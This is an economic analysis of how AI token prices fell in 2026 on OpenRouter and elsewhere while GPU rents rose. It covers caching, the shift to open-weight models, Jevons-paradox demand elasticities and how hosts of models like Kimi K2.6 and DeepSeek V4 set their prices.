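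| | Agents' share of tokens | Agents' price | Others' price | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 19% | $1.00 | $0.82 | $0.85 |
| November | 79% | $0.12 | $0.41 | $0.18 |
| If only agents' share had changed | 79% | $1.00 | $0.82 | $0.96 |
| If only the prices had changed | 19% | $0.12 | $0.41 | $0.35 |

The growth of agents would have raised the average token price by 13 percent at January's prices, but at November's prices it halved the average, from $0.35 to $0.18. It lowered the average only because the tokens agents used had become so cheap.

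Caching is one reason prices have fallen, since agents resend so much text. On OpenRouter, a new input token costs almost 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token 28 times as much. If cached text costs $0.05 per million tokens, new input costs $0.40 and output $1.40. Input makes up 99 percent of an agent's tokens. If half of that input comes from the cache, the average price is about $0.24 per million tokens. If nine tenths does, the average is about $0.10, or 59 percent less. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, told Phillips that caching by agents was helping to bring prices down.

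The other reason is that usage shifted toward open-weight models, whose share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31 percent in early December 2025 to 73 percent in the week of November 9, 2026. The closed models' share of spending implies that a closed-model token costs about eight times as much as an open-weight one. If that ratio had been the same all year and nothing else had changed, the shift would have halved the average price. The ratio is uncertain because the token shares may include free models and because it also reflects differences in caching.

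The average price fell about sixfold. The move to open-weight models could account for a factor of 2, and a rise in the cached share of agents' input from half to nine tenths could account for a factor of about 2.4. Together they would lower the average almost fivefold without a cut in any list price. However, the two effects overlap, because agents use open-weight models heavily, and OpenRouter's report doesn't give the cached share of their input in January. The prices people pay are therefore a better guide to the rest of the market. Their requests are short and gain less from caching, but their average price still halved.

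### Why token prices fell while rents rose

For a seller that runs models on rented chips, the average price is the cost of chip time per token multiplied by a markup:

average price = GPU rent per hour ÷ tokens sold per GPU-hour × markup

GPU rents at neoclouds rose by about 48 percent over the past year, according to Tunguz, while OpenRouter's average price per token fell to 16 percent of its January level. If the markup stayed the same, hosts must have sold 1.48 ÷ 0.16 = 9.3 times as many tokens per GPU-hour, including cached tokens. The multiple could be much higher for a host that paid short-term rents, which rose faster.

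Getting more tokens from each chip can lower token prices and raise rents at the same time, because tenants can bid more for a chip that produces more. A tenant who sells 10 million tokens an hour from one GPU at $1.00 per million takes in $10 an hour. If the tenant later sells 100 million an hour from that GPU at $0.16 per million, it takes in $16 an hour and can pay 60 percent more rent with the same markup.

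Part of the ninefold gain in one year comes from counting cached tokens, which take very little chip work. OpenRouter's customers also moved to models that need less chip time. For the market as a whole, the gain was probably closer to threefold, based on Epoch AI's growth rates for tokens and chip capacity.

A threefold gain in tokens per GPU-hour would be enough to explain Ramp's figures. With GPU rents up 48 percent and token prices down 48 percent, OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed 1.48 ÷ 0.52 = 2.8 times as many tokens per GPU-hour to keep their markup. This estimate is rough because the two changes cover different periods and outsiders don't know the terms on which the developers own or lease their chips.

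The evidence for each part of the explanation varies in quality:

| Cause | What researchers have measured | What nobody outside the sellers knows |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | the price gap between cached and new tokens | how the share of cached text changed over the year |
| Smaller and open-weight models | their share of tokens on OpenRouter | how much chip time each closed model needs |
| Better software and model design | about a threefold gain a year at equal performance, up to late 2025 | tokens per GPU-hour at the large developers in 2026 |
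| Seller margins | cuts in list prices | the cost of serving closed models |

The threefold gain from software and model design comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who measured how quickly the cost of open-weight models fell and divided that by the fall in hardware prices. They used open-weight models because any host can run them, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of the chips. The estimate assumes that hosts' margins stayed constant and that hardware was getting cheaper, but in 2026 the rent for the same chip went up.

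Long contracts also delay the effect of rents on token prices, because a host faces the increase only when its lease ends. CoreWeave has raised prices by 30 to 50 percent at renewal, according to Tunguz. However, a host with an old lease could often sublet its chips at the new rent. If it keeps selling tokens instead, it either earns more from them than it would by subletting or accepts a lower return to keep its customers.

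Some of the 2026 price cuts were probably made to win customers, which reduced sellers' margins. 财联社's *Token支出指数，自峰值已腰斩* (2026) quotes Charles-Henry Monchau, head of investments at the Swiss financial group Syz, who attributed the index's fall to Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which had pushed American developers to cut prices, and to the lower cost of producing tokens. Luna's price fell 80 percent in a single day, which is hard to explain by a gain in throughput on that day. But OpenAI may have been earning a wide margin on Luna beforehand, or may have made it cheaper to run over several months and then passed on the savings all at once.

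Prices fell further in the autumn. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price fell 39 percent between October and November. Silicon Data's index fell 18 percent in the week to November 21 alone. Chips cannot have become that much more productive in a week, so most of that week's drop must have come from price cuts or from customers switching models.

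## How demand responds when prices fall

Between early January and late November 2026, the average price of paid tokens on OpenRouter fell 84 percent, while customers' weekly use of them rose 52-fold and their spending rose 8.4-fold. Many people in the industry call this the Jevons paradox, but they use the name for three different claims: that cheaper AI increases token use, that it increases total use of compute and energy, and that it increases total spending.

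Token use nearly always rises when prices fall, but that doesn't show whether compute use or total spending rises too. Chip makers and power companies need compute to grow, and investors in data centres need spending to grow. In June 2026 Fortune quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, describing rising AI bills as "Jevons paradox in action". He argued that when tokens get cheaper, companies run more agents and automate more work, and so spend more in total. By November Phillips was objecting that token use had surged, as Jevons would have expected, but that growth in spending, which Wall Street cares about, had slowed sharply.

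### From coal to compute

Jevons expected more efficient steam engines to increase Britain's coal use. He made the argument in 1865 in *The Coal Question*, whose full title mentions the "Probable Exhaustion of Our Coal Mines" (Kent Clark Center, *Coal, AI & Jevons*, 2025). The writer Newport explains that Jevons thought people would find more uses for engines that were cheaper to run. Britain would burn more coal if the amount of work done by steam grew faster than the coal needed for each piece of work shrank.

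For AI, compute takes the place of coal and tokens take the place of the engine's work. Suppose hosts learn to serve k times as many tokens per GPU-hour, and competition brings the price down to 1/k of its old level. With the same demand curve as before, quantity = A × price^(−e), the changes are

tokens: new ÷ old = k^e

compute: new ÷ old = k^e ÷ k = k^(e−1)

spending: new ÷ old = k^e ÷ k = k^(e−1)

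Compute and spending follow the same formula because each token needs 1/k of the chip time and costs 1/k of the money. Both grow if e is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. These are the results of a tenfold gain in efficiency:

| Elasticity | Tokens | Compute and spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 1.6 times |
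| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, token use more than triples and two thirds of the chips fall idle.

Compute use and spending change by different proportions when the price doesn't track the cost. If a host halves its price by accepting a thinner margin, with no gain in efficiency, and the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy 41 percent more tokens, which takes 41 percent more compute, but spend 29 percent less. If the host instead doubles its efficiency and keeps the old price, customers buy the same number of tokens and spend the same amount, but the host needs half the compute. A price war can therefore fill data centres while hosts' revenue falls.

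Energy use roughly follows GPU-hours, since a busy chip draws much the same power however many tokens it produces. The IEA found that AI data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025, even though energy per task was falling quickly. The Jevons paradox could produce this pattern, but so could growth in demand for AI that had nothing to do with price.

### Scarce chips take back part of the price cut

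The calculation so far assumes that hosts can always rent more GPUs at the same rent. When every chip is already busy, a k-fold gain in efficiency multiplies the supply of tokens by k, and the earlier formula for a market-clearing price gives

new token price ÷ old token price = k^(−1/e)

new GPU rent ÷ old GPU rent = k × k^(−1/e) = k^(1−1/e)

After a tenfold efficiency gain, if the elasticity is 1.2, GPU rents rise 47 percent and the token price falls 85 percent, rather than the 90 percent it would fall if rents stayed constant. At an elasticity of 2, rents more than triple and the token price falls only 68 percent. Chip owners thus collect part of the savings. When new chips arrive, rents fall and more of the savings reach customers. If the elasticity is below 1, the efficiency gain itself lowers rents.

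Token prices fell in November while GPU rents rose. EconoTimes reports that neoclouds' monthly prices rose 4.4 percent for the A100, 6.7 percent for the H100 and 10.9 percent for the B200, while paid token use grew 79 percent. Ornn's index had already begun to fall by then, but it tracks short rentals, which react sooner. An elasticity of demand above 1 would produce this pattern, but so would a wave of new customers who came for reasons other than price.

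### Price differences between hosts

To isolate the effect of price, Demirer and colleagues used a convenient feature of open-weight models: many hosts sell the same model at different prices, and the prices change often. If one host cuts its price for a DeepSeek model on a Tuesday and the others don't, the model's quality can't explain why that host then gets more requests. Their data covered 32,539 combinations of host, model and day in 2025. They estimated

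log(tokens) = β × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and maximum request length + fixed effects

where −β is the elasticity. Fixed effects remove whatever stays constant within a group, such as a model's general popularity. The answer depends on which groups they include:

| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| the date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| the date and the model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
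| the model on that date, and each host's usual level for that model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate is too low because it compares models of different quality. Better models cost more but also attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price. The last estimate is the most credible of the three, but its standard error gives a likely range of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true value could be above or below 1.

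Even if the elasticity estimate of 1.11 were precise, it would overstate how much the whole market responds to price. If two hosts each sell 50 million tokens a day of the same model and one cuts its price by 10 percent, an elasticity of 1.11 means its sales rise to about 56 million. If all the extra sales came from the other host, the two would still sell 100 million tokens, and total demand would not have changed. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the elasticity for the market is substantially smaller than 1.11, which is evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. Some of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends many requests to a cheap host, rather than from customers' decisions.

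The estimate is a less reliable guide to changes over a year because it measures how buyers react to daily price changes, and a firm may need months to notice that a task has become affordable, build software for it and get a budget. An elasticity as low as 1.11 also suggests that many customers pick a host and stop comparing prices, since hosts selling identical models should otherwise lose customers quickly when they charge more than their rivals. Demirer and colleagues do not rule out that demand responds much more over several years.

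They also looked at what happened when new models came out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took its users almost one for one from the previous Claude model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, seemed to add new use without taking much from other models. Testing the Jevons argument requires this kind of evidence about the size of the market. However, they had no comparison group, and total token use was already growing.

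### Groups of models and an assumed market size

Lisk's student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), tried to estimate the response for closed models too. Sellers hardly ever changed the price of an individual model, so such changes made up only about 0.02 percent of the price variation in the data between August 2025 and February 2026. Lisk therefore grouped models by developer and tier (flagship, balanced or value), which gave 20 products whose average prices did change.

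A group's average price also falls when its users shift to a cheaper model within it, so comparing price and use directly would be misleading. Lisk instead predicted each group's price from the number and quality of its competitors, and used that prediction to estimate how buyers respond to price. He estimated an elasticity of 0.78. He also found that buyers mostly switch within the open-weight group or within the closed group. When one product's price rises 10 percent, use of a typical product in the same group rises 1.3 percent, while use of one in the other group rises less than 0.1 percent.

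The figure of 0.78 depends on a guess about how much AI use happens outside OpenRouter. Lisk assumed that the potential market was always twice the tokens he observed. With a multiple of 1.5 instead, the elasticity becomes 1.10, which is above the threshold. Weekly tokens tripled during those six months, but the estimate can't capture any part of that growth caused by lower prices, because the model assumes that the potential market grew at the same rate. The model measures how the groups compete for a market of a given size.

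### A discount with a comparison model

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI discounted two models in its GPT-5.6 family, Terra and Luna, but left a third, Sol, at its list price, so the change resembles an experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use from July 27 to August 14 with use in the preceding weeks. Customers first got 50 percent off both models. After OpenAI also cut the two models' list prices on July 30, customers paid 10 percent of Luna's original price and 40 percent of Terra's.

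| Model | Price for most of the period | Daily tokens | Approximate spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% of original | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| Terra | 40% of original | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Sol | unchanged | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | |

The spending and elasticity figures are calculated from the other two columns, as if the larger discounts had applied from the start. Sol's use barely rose until August 17, when Sol was discounted too and its use jumped immediately. Growing interest in OpenAI's models therefore probably doesn't explain all of the growth in use of Terra and Luna.

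These elasticities again describe single products. Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent, and OpenRouter attributes about three quarters of the gain to other companies' models. But shares add up to 100 percent, so a gain for some models lowers the others' shares even if every extra token is new. Use of models from outside OpenAI rose slightly during the discount. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether the discount brought in new work or captured growth that would have gone to competitors.

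Usage after the discount shows that any such ratio can mislead. When the 50 percent discount ended, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, yet over the next six days customers used 38 percent more of the two models' tokens per day than during the discount. About a third of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models kept doing so, and they must have included some large accounts. These customers had presumably tested the models during the discount and then moved more work to them. A calculation based only on prices and quantities for those weeks would suggest that raising the price increases demand.

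### Tokens against dollars in 2026

OpenRouter also publishes an elasticity for its whole marketplace, based on how fast tokens grow as the average price falls. According to EconoTimes, it was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third, and 1.2 in the fourth through November 16. On this measure, lower prices raised total spending a lot in the spring but only a little by autumn.

The monthly figures allow a check. From October to November, paid token use rose 79 percent and the average price fell 39 percent, so spending should have grown by

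1.79 × 0.61 = 1.09

or about 9 percent. EconoTimes gives 8 percent, which is the same after rounding, and compares it with 40 percent growth in October. Dividing 79 by 39 would suggest an elasticity of 2, but the logarithmic formula gives 1.18, close to OpenRouter's 1.2. The simple ratio misleads because a 39 percent price cut requires 64 percent more tokens just to keep spending level.

| Period in 2026 | Tokens | Spending | Average price | Implied elasticity |
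|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week of January 5 to week of November 16 | 44 times | 7.6 times | −83% | 2.2 |
| October to November | +79% | +8% | −39% | 1.2 |
| Latest four weeks against the four before | +39% | 0% | −28% | 1.0 |

The last two rows cover similar periods but differ widely on token growth, probably because the counts include different traffic. Both show that spending had almost stopped growing. Flat spending as prices fall suggests an elasticity of 1, although Kedrosky described it as falling "ever closer to zero". At zero, price cuts would not increase usage.

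OpenRouter's token traffic grew 52-fold over the year, but the earlier estimate that hosts sold about nine times as many tokens per GPU-hour implies that the GPU-hours behind it grew a little under sixfold. If sellers cut their margins, GPU-hours grew by more than that.

American businesses followed a similar course, according to Ramp's records of what its customers pay. Tunguz reports that token use grew 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold, and gives an elasticity of 4.3. But those growth rates imply that the average price fell 58 percent and that the elasticity was 2.8. The figure of 4.3 follows from a price fall of 43 percent, which he also quotes. Similarly, he gives an elasticity of 6.8 for OpenRouter, but his growth rates imply 4.5. All of these elasticities are above 1, but the discrepancies are large enough to make any single figure from the post unreliable.

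Ara Kharazian of Ramp told Phillips that the companies using AI the most were also slowing their spending the fastest. Inexperience is unlikely to explain this, because the heaviest users have already found many of the valuable tasks and know how to move work to cheaper models. OpenRouter likewise suggests that businesses began to manage their AI costs more urgently after early October, when weekly spending stopped keeping pace with token use.

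Anthropic's accounts are the strongest counter-evidence. Tunguz reports from its IPO filing that revenue grew 13.6-fold, to $16.3 billion, in the first half of 2026. Net revenue retention was 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which lowered the cost of a task, and its quarterly sales growth rose from 48 to 132 percent. Tunguz infers an elasticity well above 1. If the two-thirds cut in Opus's list price had caused the whole acceleration and had applied to everything Anthropic sells, the elasticity would be about 1.4. Because only Opus got cheaper, the elasticity would have to be higher to produce the same acceleration.

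But Opus 4.5 was also a better model than the one it replaced, and some customers would have bought more of it even at the old price. The half-year ended before Anthropic's August price cuts, so these results don't show how customers responded to the cuts.

### Why growth ratios do not measure the response to price

Dividing the growth in tokens by the fall in price gives the elasticity only if nothing else changed. In 2026 a great deal else did. Suppose tokens would have grown G-fold over a quarter at a constant price, because models improved and companies found new uses. Then

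tokens: new ÷ old = G × (old price ÷ new price)^e

and taking logarithms gives

measured elasticity = e + ln(G) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

The extra term is large when prices hardly move, because all the growth from other causes is then credited to a tiny price cut. Take made-up quarters in which tokens would have grown 67 percent anyway and the true elasticity is always 0.6:

| Price fall in the quarter | Growth in tokens | Growth in spending | Measured elasticity |
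|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 60% | 5.5 |
| 40% | 127% | 36% | 1.6 |
| 58% | 181% | 18% | 1.2 |

The measured elasticity drops exactly as OpenRouter's did, from 5.5 to 1.6 to 1.2, although buyers never become less sensitive to price. In every row the price cut reduces spending, which would have grown 67 percent without it. OpenRouter's actual price falls in those quarters may have been different, and its buyers may really have become less responsive. But its series would look the same in both cases, and a measured elasticity of 1.2 doesn't show that the true elasticity is above 1.

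The average price can also fall because demand grew. In the earlier example of customers who added new work on a small model, total tokens quadrupled and the average price halved without any seller changing a price. The formula gives an elasticity of 2 for that case. Something like this happened on OpenRouter with agents, which buy a lot of cheap cached text. Their share of spending rose from about a fifth in December 2025 to 54 percent in November 2026. If total spending grew 8.4-fold, spending by agents grew more than twentyfold and everyone else's grew about fivefold.

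New models cause further jumps in demand. Andreessen Horowitz's *Jevons or Bust* describes how the use of AI for coding levelled off in April, June and August 2025 and climbed to a new high each time, so a flat month is poor evidence that demand is exhausted. Most of the latest climb came from an xAI model that quickly took about 60 percent of OpenRouter's coding tokens. The model was cheap, but it was also new and good at coding, so a surge after a release is poor evidence of a response to price.

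Comparing different models at one moment has the opposite bias and understates how much buyers care about price, because expensive models tend to be better. Aubakirova's *State of AI* analysed cost and usage across 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens at the end of 2025. Tunguz (2025) concluded from it that price elasticity was weak, because even drastic differences in cost did not fully shift demand. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity estimate rose from 0.55 to 1.08 once they removed differences in model quality by comparing only hosts of the same model.

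A seller could settle much of this by giving a randomly chosen group of customers a lasting discount and tracking their total AI spending. Tracking the total is difficult because no seller sees what its customers spend elsewhere.

### Whether cheaper tokens can pay for data centres

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent $560 billion on capital investment in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Dubach. To earn 15 percent a year on that sum over five years, they would need about $167 billion a year on top of electricity and staff costs. That estimate is too high as a target for AI alone, because some of the money went into other things and buildings outlast chips. But it is still several times what Anthropic earns at its first-half rate, and it rises every quarter as the companies keep investing.

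Dubach accepts that demand for tokens is real. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion two years later, 330 times as many. But the number of tokens sold to developers through Google's API grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, API revenue grows only if the average price per token falls by less than 78 percent a year. The price of a fixed level of performance has been falling faster than that. Dubach concedes that the comparison proves nothing by itself, because Google's customers don't all buy the cheapest adequate model.

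His main argument is that budgets limit spending even when prices fall. Suppose a bank's head of operations has $2 million for AI contract review, and the vendor cuts its token price tenfold. The bank can now review ten times as many contracts for the same money, but to spend more, the head of operations would have to persuade the finance department that a cheaper product deserves a bigger budget. The vendor therefore sells ten times as many tokens for the same revenue, which is an elasticity of exactly 1. A bank that already reviews every contract would spend less.

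Fixed budgets describe this year's spending better than spending over the next five years. When a model becomes cheap enough, developers build agents that call it hundreds of times for one task, which nobody would have budgeted for at the old price. Dubach himself raises this possibility. Budgets also change once a purchase proves profitable. A bank that saves $5 million on lawyers may readily approve a second $2 million of AI spending.

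When elasticity is near 1, price cuts add almost nothing to AI revenue, so growth has to come from better models and new kinds of work. Dubach thinks the added revenue must come largely from what companies now pay people, which is why some AI vendors have started to charge for completed work instead of tokens. He also observes that most spending goes to the most capable models. Open-weight models handle 19 percent of tokens in large companies but receive 4 percent of the spending.

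Tunguz compares GPUs with light and copper. Light became so cheap that people used 25,000 times as much of it, while lighting revenue stayed flat as a share of the economy. For copper, both use and total spending grew. He finds that GPUs have so far resembled copper, since their rents rose, and that the closest parallel for tokens is computer processors. Ordinary processors became very cheap, while each new generation of the best ones increased total spending on processors.

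## What sets the price of an open-weight model

Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, but whoever runs it has to pay for chips by the hour. The August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters and takes up 893 gigabytes, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026). The GB200, the older of the two Blackwell GPUs in Epoch AI's capacity estimate, has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so a host needs at least five of them to hold the model. A server with eight GPUs at $6 an hour each costs about $35,000 a month.

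Any company that pays the cost of serving an open-weight model can sell it by the token, if the licence allows it. If one host charges much more than its costs, another can offer the same weights for less, so competition should push the price down towards the cost of serving.

### The cost of a million tokens

Epoch AI estimated that a rack of 72 GPUs running Kimi K2.6 produces about 400,000 output tokens a second on short requests. That is about 5,600 a second per GPU, or 20 million an hour. At a rent of $6:

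$6 ÷ 20 million tokens = $0.30 per million output tokens

Each of these requests has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so the $0.30 also covers processing 8 million input tokens. The host can recover this cost through its price for either input or output tokens. A GPU produces fewer output tokens on longer requests, about 40 times fewer at 128,000 input tokens, and the cost per output token rises in proportion.

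The page for OpenRouter's *Kimi K2.6* lists the model at $0.58 per million input tokens and $2.44 per million output tokens. It shows this as a 39 percent discount, which implies a full price of $0.95 and $4.00. At the discounted price, a customer with short requests pays 8 × $0.58 + $2.44 = $7.08 for every million output tokens and the input that goes with them:

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per GPU-hour | Cost per million output tokens, with their input | Customer's charge for the same tokens, without caching | Charge ÷ cost |
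|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 million | $0.30 | $7 | 24 |
| 25,000 | 6 million | $1 | $17 | 17 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 million | $12 | $77 | 6 |

These ratios are large partly because the cost figures assume ideal conditions, with a full rack of the newest chips always busy. The cost figures may be too low even for a busy chip. In *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200*, SemiAnalysis measured 3,449 tokens a second per GPU on requests of the same length, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. That is 12.4 million tokens an hour, or $0.48 per million tokens if the GPU rents for $6 an hour.

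The headline figure does not separate input tokens from output tokens. If it covers only output tokens, it roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate, and the $7.08 charge is about 15 times the cost. If it covers both, one token in nine is output, so the cost is about $4.35 per million output tokens and the charge is 1.6 times the cost.

Market prices fit the higher cost estimate better. Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* lists 22 hosts, and the cheapest charges about $1.13 per million tokens for a mix of five input tokens to one output token. If the true cost were a few cents, a host with idle chips could charge a fraction of the others' prices and still make money. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot's full price for Kimi K2.6 is close to cost, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's own throughput estimate unless the chips run far below capacity.

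### Why posted prices are above the floor

Idle time raises the cost per token, but it can't explain a 24-fold gap by itself, since the chips would have to be idle 96 percent of the time. Combined with a higher cost per token while the chips are running, it can easily use up a 1.6-fold margin.

Serving tokens faster also costs more. Epoch AI assumed that each user receives at least 35 tokens a second, which it considers about the slowest speed that people find acceptable. A host that promises 150 tokens a second has to put fewer users on each chip. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model and found that those with higher throughput charged more. They found no statistically significant link between price and the other attributes they tested.

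Because of caching, customers pay less than posted prices suggest. DeepSeek designed V4.1 Flash, a 552-billion-parameter open-weight model, to reread long texts cheaply. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends the same 500,000 tokens 100 times. Rereading them costs $0.15 on V4.1 Flash outside peak hours and $15 on Kimi K3, another open-weight model.

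OpenRouter's average prices suggest how much caching matters. Epoch AI's figures imply that serving the longest requests without caching costs about $0.09 per million tokens, input and output combined. Agents' requests on OpenRouter were priced at an average of $0.12 per million tokens in November, including requests to closed models, which cost much more. A host that reprocessed all of an agent's text at every step would have little left over at those prices. OpenRouter estimates that caching accounts for 33 percent of the year's fall in the average price and that customers moving to open-weight models account for 28 percent, according to 凤凰网科技.

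### Many hosts, few crowded models

Hosts have kept entering the market since Demirer and colleagues counted 90 in December 2025. OpenRouter, which seems to count differently, reports a rise from 78 to 131 over the following year. The frequent price changes for open-weight models also suggest that hosts compete.

But hosts concentrate on a small number of models. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found 137 open-weight models with a single host, 32 with two, and only 14 with ten or more. A new host has to keep enough chips running to hold the whole model, however few customers it has, so an unpopular model may not support a second host. The threat of entry still limits a lone host's price, but only to the level at which a rival could cover the cost of running half-empty servers.

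Even for popular models, prices have not converged. Demirer and colleagues found that the standard deviation of hosts' prices for the same open-weight model can be as high as 1.7 times the average price.

Part of the spread comes from the way hosts divide the bill between new input, cached input and output. The price tracker ModelIndex.ai, in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), listed 31 hosts of that model on October 8. The last two columns here show what a customer would pay per million tokens for two kinds of work. The agent's tokens are 99 percent input, nine tenths of it cached, and the short requests have eight input tokens for each output token and no caching:

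| Host | New input | Cached input | Output | Agent's average | Short requests' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relace | $0.018 | $0.010 | $1.00 | $0.021 | $0.13 |
| Wafer | $0.045 | $0.044 | $1.20 | $0.056 | $0.17 |
| Decart | $0.09 | $0.018 | $0.18 | $0.027 | $0.10 |
| DeepInfra | $0.14 | $0.004 | $0.42 | $0.022 | $0.17 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.024 | $0.20 |
| Modal | $0.30 | $0.030 | $1.20 | $0.068 | $0.40 |

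The price of new input varies 17-fold between these hosts, but the agent's bill varies only about threefold and the bill for short requests fourfold. Wafer charges less than a third of DeepSeek's price for new input, but the agent's total bill would be more than twice as high at Wafer.

A low price for new input can also come with a high price for cached input. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows Relace charging $0.65 for new input when Moonshot's own price was $3. But Relace charged $0.45 for cached input, against Moonshot's $0.30, so the same agent would save 17 percent overall, not the 78 percent it saves on new input.

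The remaining price spread partly reflects differences in service. Some hosts store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8, which halves the memory the model needs but can make its answers slightly worse. Decart, the host with the lowest output price in the table, does this. Hosts ran Kimi K3 at speeds ranging from 7 to 150 tokens a second. They also differ in which country they operate from and what they may do with customers' data, and a bank may pay more for the terms it needs.

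Many hosts seem to base their prices on the developer's price. Four hosts of V4.1 Flash charged exactly 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 times DeepSeek's off-peak price for both input and output. At least five charged exactly twice the off-peak price, which is DeepSeek's peak rate, at all hours. Hosts that set prices from their own costs would be unlikely to arrive at such exact multiples. Among the 22 hosts of Kimi K2.6 in Token Monopoly, seven charged the same as Moonshot and eleven charged less.

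Customers give hosts some room to do this. Together AI was the most expensive of the 22 hosts, 54 percent above the cheapest, but The Star's *As companies race for cheaper AI options, this startup pitches a solution* (2026) reports that its revenue had reached a rate of $1.2 billion a year. The elasticity of 1.11 that Demirer and colleagues measured between hosts implies a large markup. A host that pays c for each token and sells A × p^(−e) tokens at price p earns

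profit = (p − c) × A × p^(−e)

which is highest when

p = c × e ÷ (e − 1)

At an elasticity of 1.11, the most profitable price is about ten times cost. At 1.5, near the top of the estimate's likely range, it is three times cost, and at 5 it is only 25 percent above cost. Customers probably respond more to price over months than over days, so hosts that care about next year's sales should charge less than the formula gives.

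New hosts can remove the profit from serving a model without lowering its price much. Suppose a model has enough traffic to fill two servers, and ten hosts each run one. Every server is then idle 80 percent of the time, so each host's cost per token is five times what it would be on a full server. None of the hosts earns much, although the price is far above the cost per token on a full server. Competition brings the price down to that cost only if customers move quickly to cheaper hosts and the traffic ends up on fewer, busier servers.

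### How a rise in rents reaches the token price

A host's cost per token is its GPU rent divided by the tokens it sells per GPU-hour, so the floor on its price moves in proportion to rent. If the rent doubles from $6 to $12, Epoch AI's figures put the cost at $0.60 per million output tokens on short requests and $24 on the longest ones. But a shortage can also put idle chips to work. If the rent doubles while a host's chips go from 30 percent busy to 60 percent, its cost per token stays the same.

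How much a rise in chip rent raises the posted price depends on the host's margin. Kimi K2.6 customers pay $7.08 per million output tokens. If serving those tokens costs $0.30, a doubling of rent takes up another 4 percent of the price, which hosts can absorb. If it costs $4.35, a doubling raises the cost to $8.70, and hosts must either raise prices or stop selling the model. At the B200's peak rent of about $9.95 in November 2026, the $4.35 estimate rises to $7.20, so a host renting at that rate would have lost money even with its chips fully used, while hosts with older, cheaper leases could have kept selling.

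The record of 2026 shows price rises, but they do not follow rents closely. Chinese developers make most of the popular open-weight models, and several of them raised prices:

| Date in 2026 | Seller | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February | Zhipu | API prices up by as much as 100 percent |
| March and April | Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent | higher cloud prices; Alibaba's AI computing up 5 to 34 percent |
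| April | Zhipu | second rise, as it announced the open-weight GLM-5.1 |
| May | DeepSeek | 75 percent discount on V4 Pro made permanent |
| July | DeepSeek | V4 prices double at peak hours |
| August | DeepSeek | V4 prices up more than fourfold at peak hours |
| September | DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash launched 9 percent below V4 Flash's new output price |

CnTechPost's *Surging AI demand forces Tencent Cloud to increase computing service fees* (2026) reports that Zhipu first raised prices after demand for its new flagship model left it short of compute. Zhipu had raised prices three times by August, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*. Expensive hardware led the cloud companies to raise their prices, which Caixin's *Alibaba, Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026) describes as a reversal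 of years of heavy discounting. The Wire China notes that AI companies can't cut costs through volume the way solar panel makers do. Once its chips are full, a host needs about twice as many chips to sell twice as many tokens.

DeepSeek fits this pattern less well. Its May discount came when GPU rents were near their spring peak, and *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) traces a price war among Chinese developers to that discount. Analysts quoted in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* thought DeepSeek could afford the discount because it had adapted its models to cheaper Huawei chips and was spreading its fixed costs over more use. They also thought the company wanted developers to build on its platform.

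On Ornn's index, the B200's rent was almost the same in late August as at the end of May, yet over those three months DeepSeek replaced a permanent discount with a price more than four times as high. Rents in the international market therefore can't explain the change. More likely, customers attracted by the low price wanted more than DeepSeek's own chips could serve. The price of cached input rose most, from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens at peak hours, as Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reports. This twelvefold increase falls mainly on agents, which resend the most text.

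DeepSeek could raise only its own price, because other hosts already had the V4 weights. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts output prices for V4 Flash models* (2026) tracked the price of V4 Flash on OpenRouter. In late October it was $0.44 for input and $1.32 for output, which matched DeepSeek's peak output rate. By November 17 it had fallen to $0.06 and $0.18, although B200 rents were near their high for the year that month.

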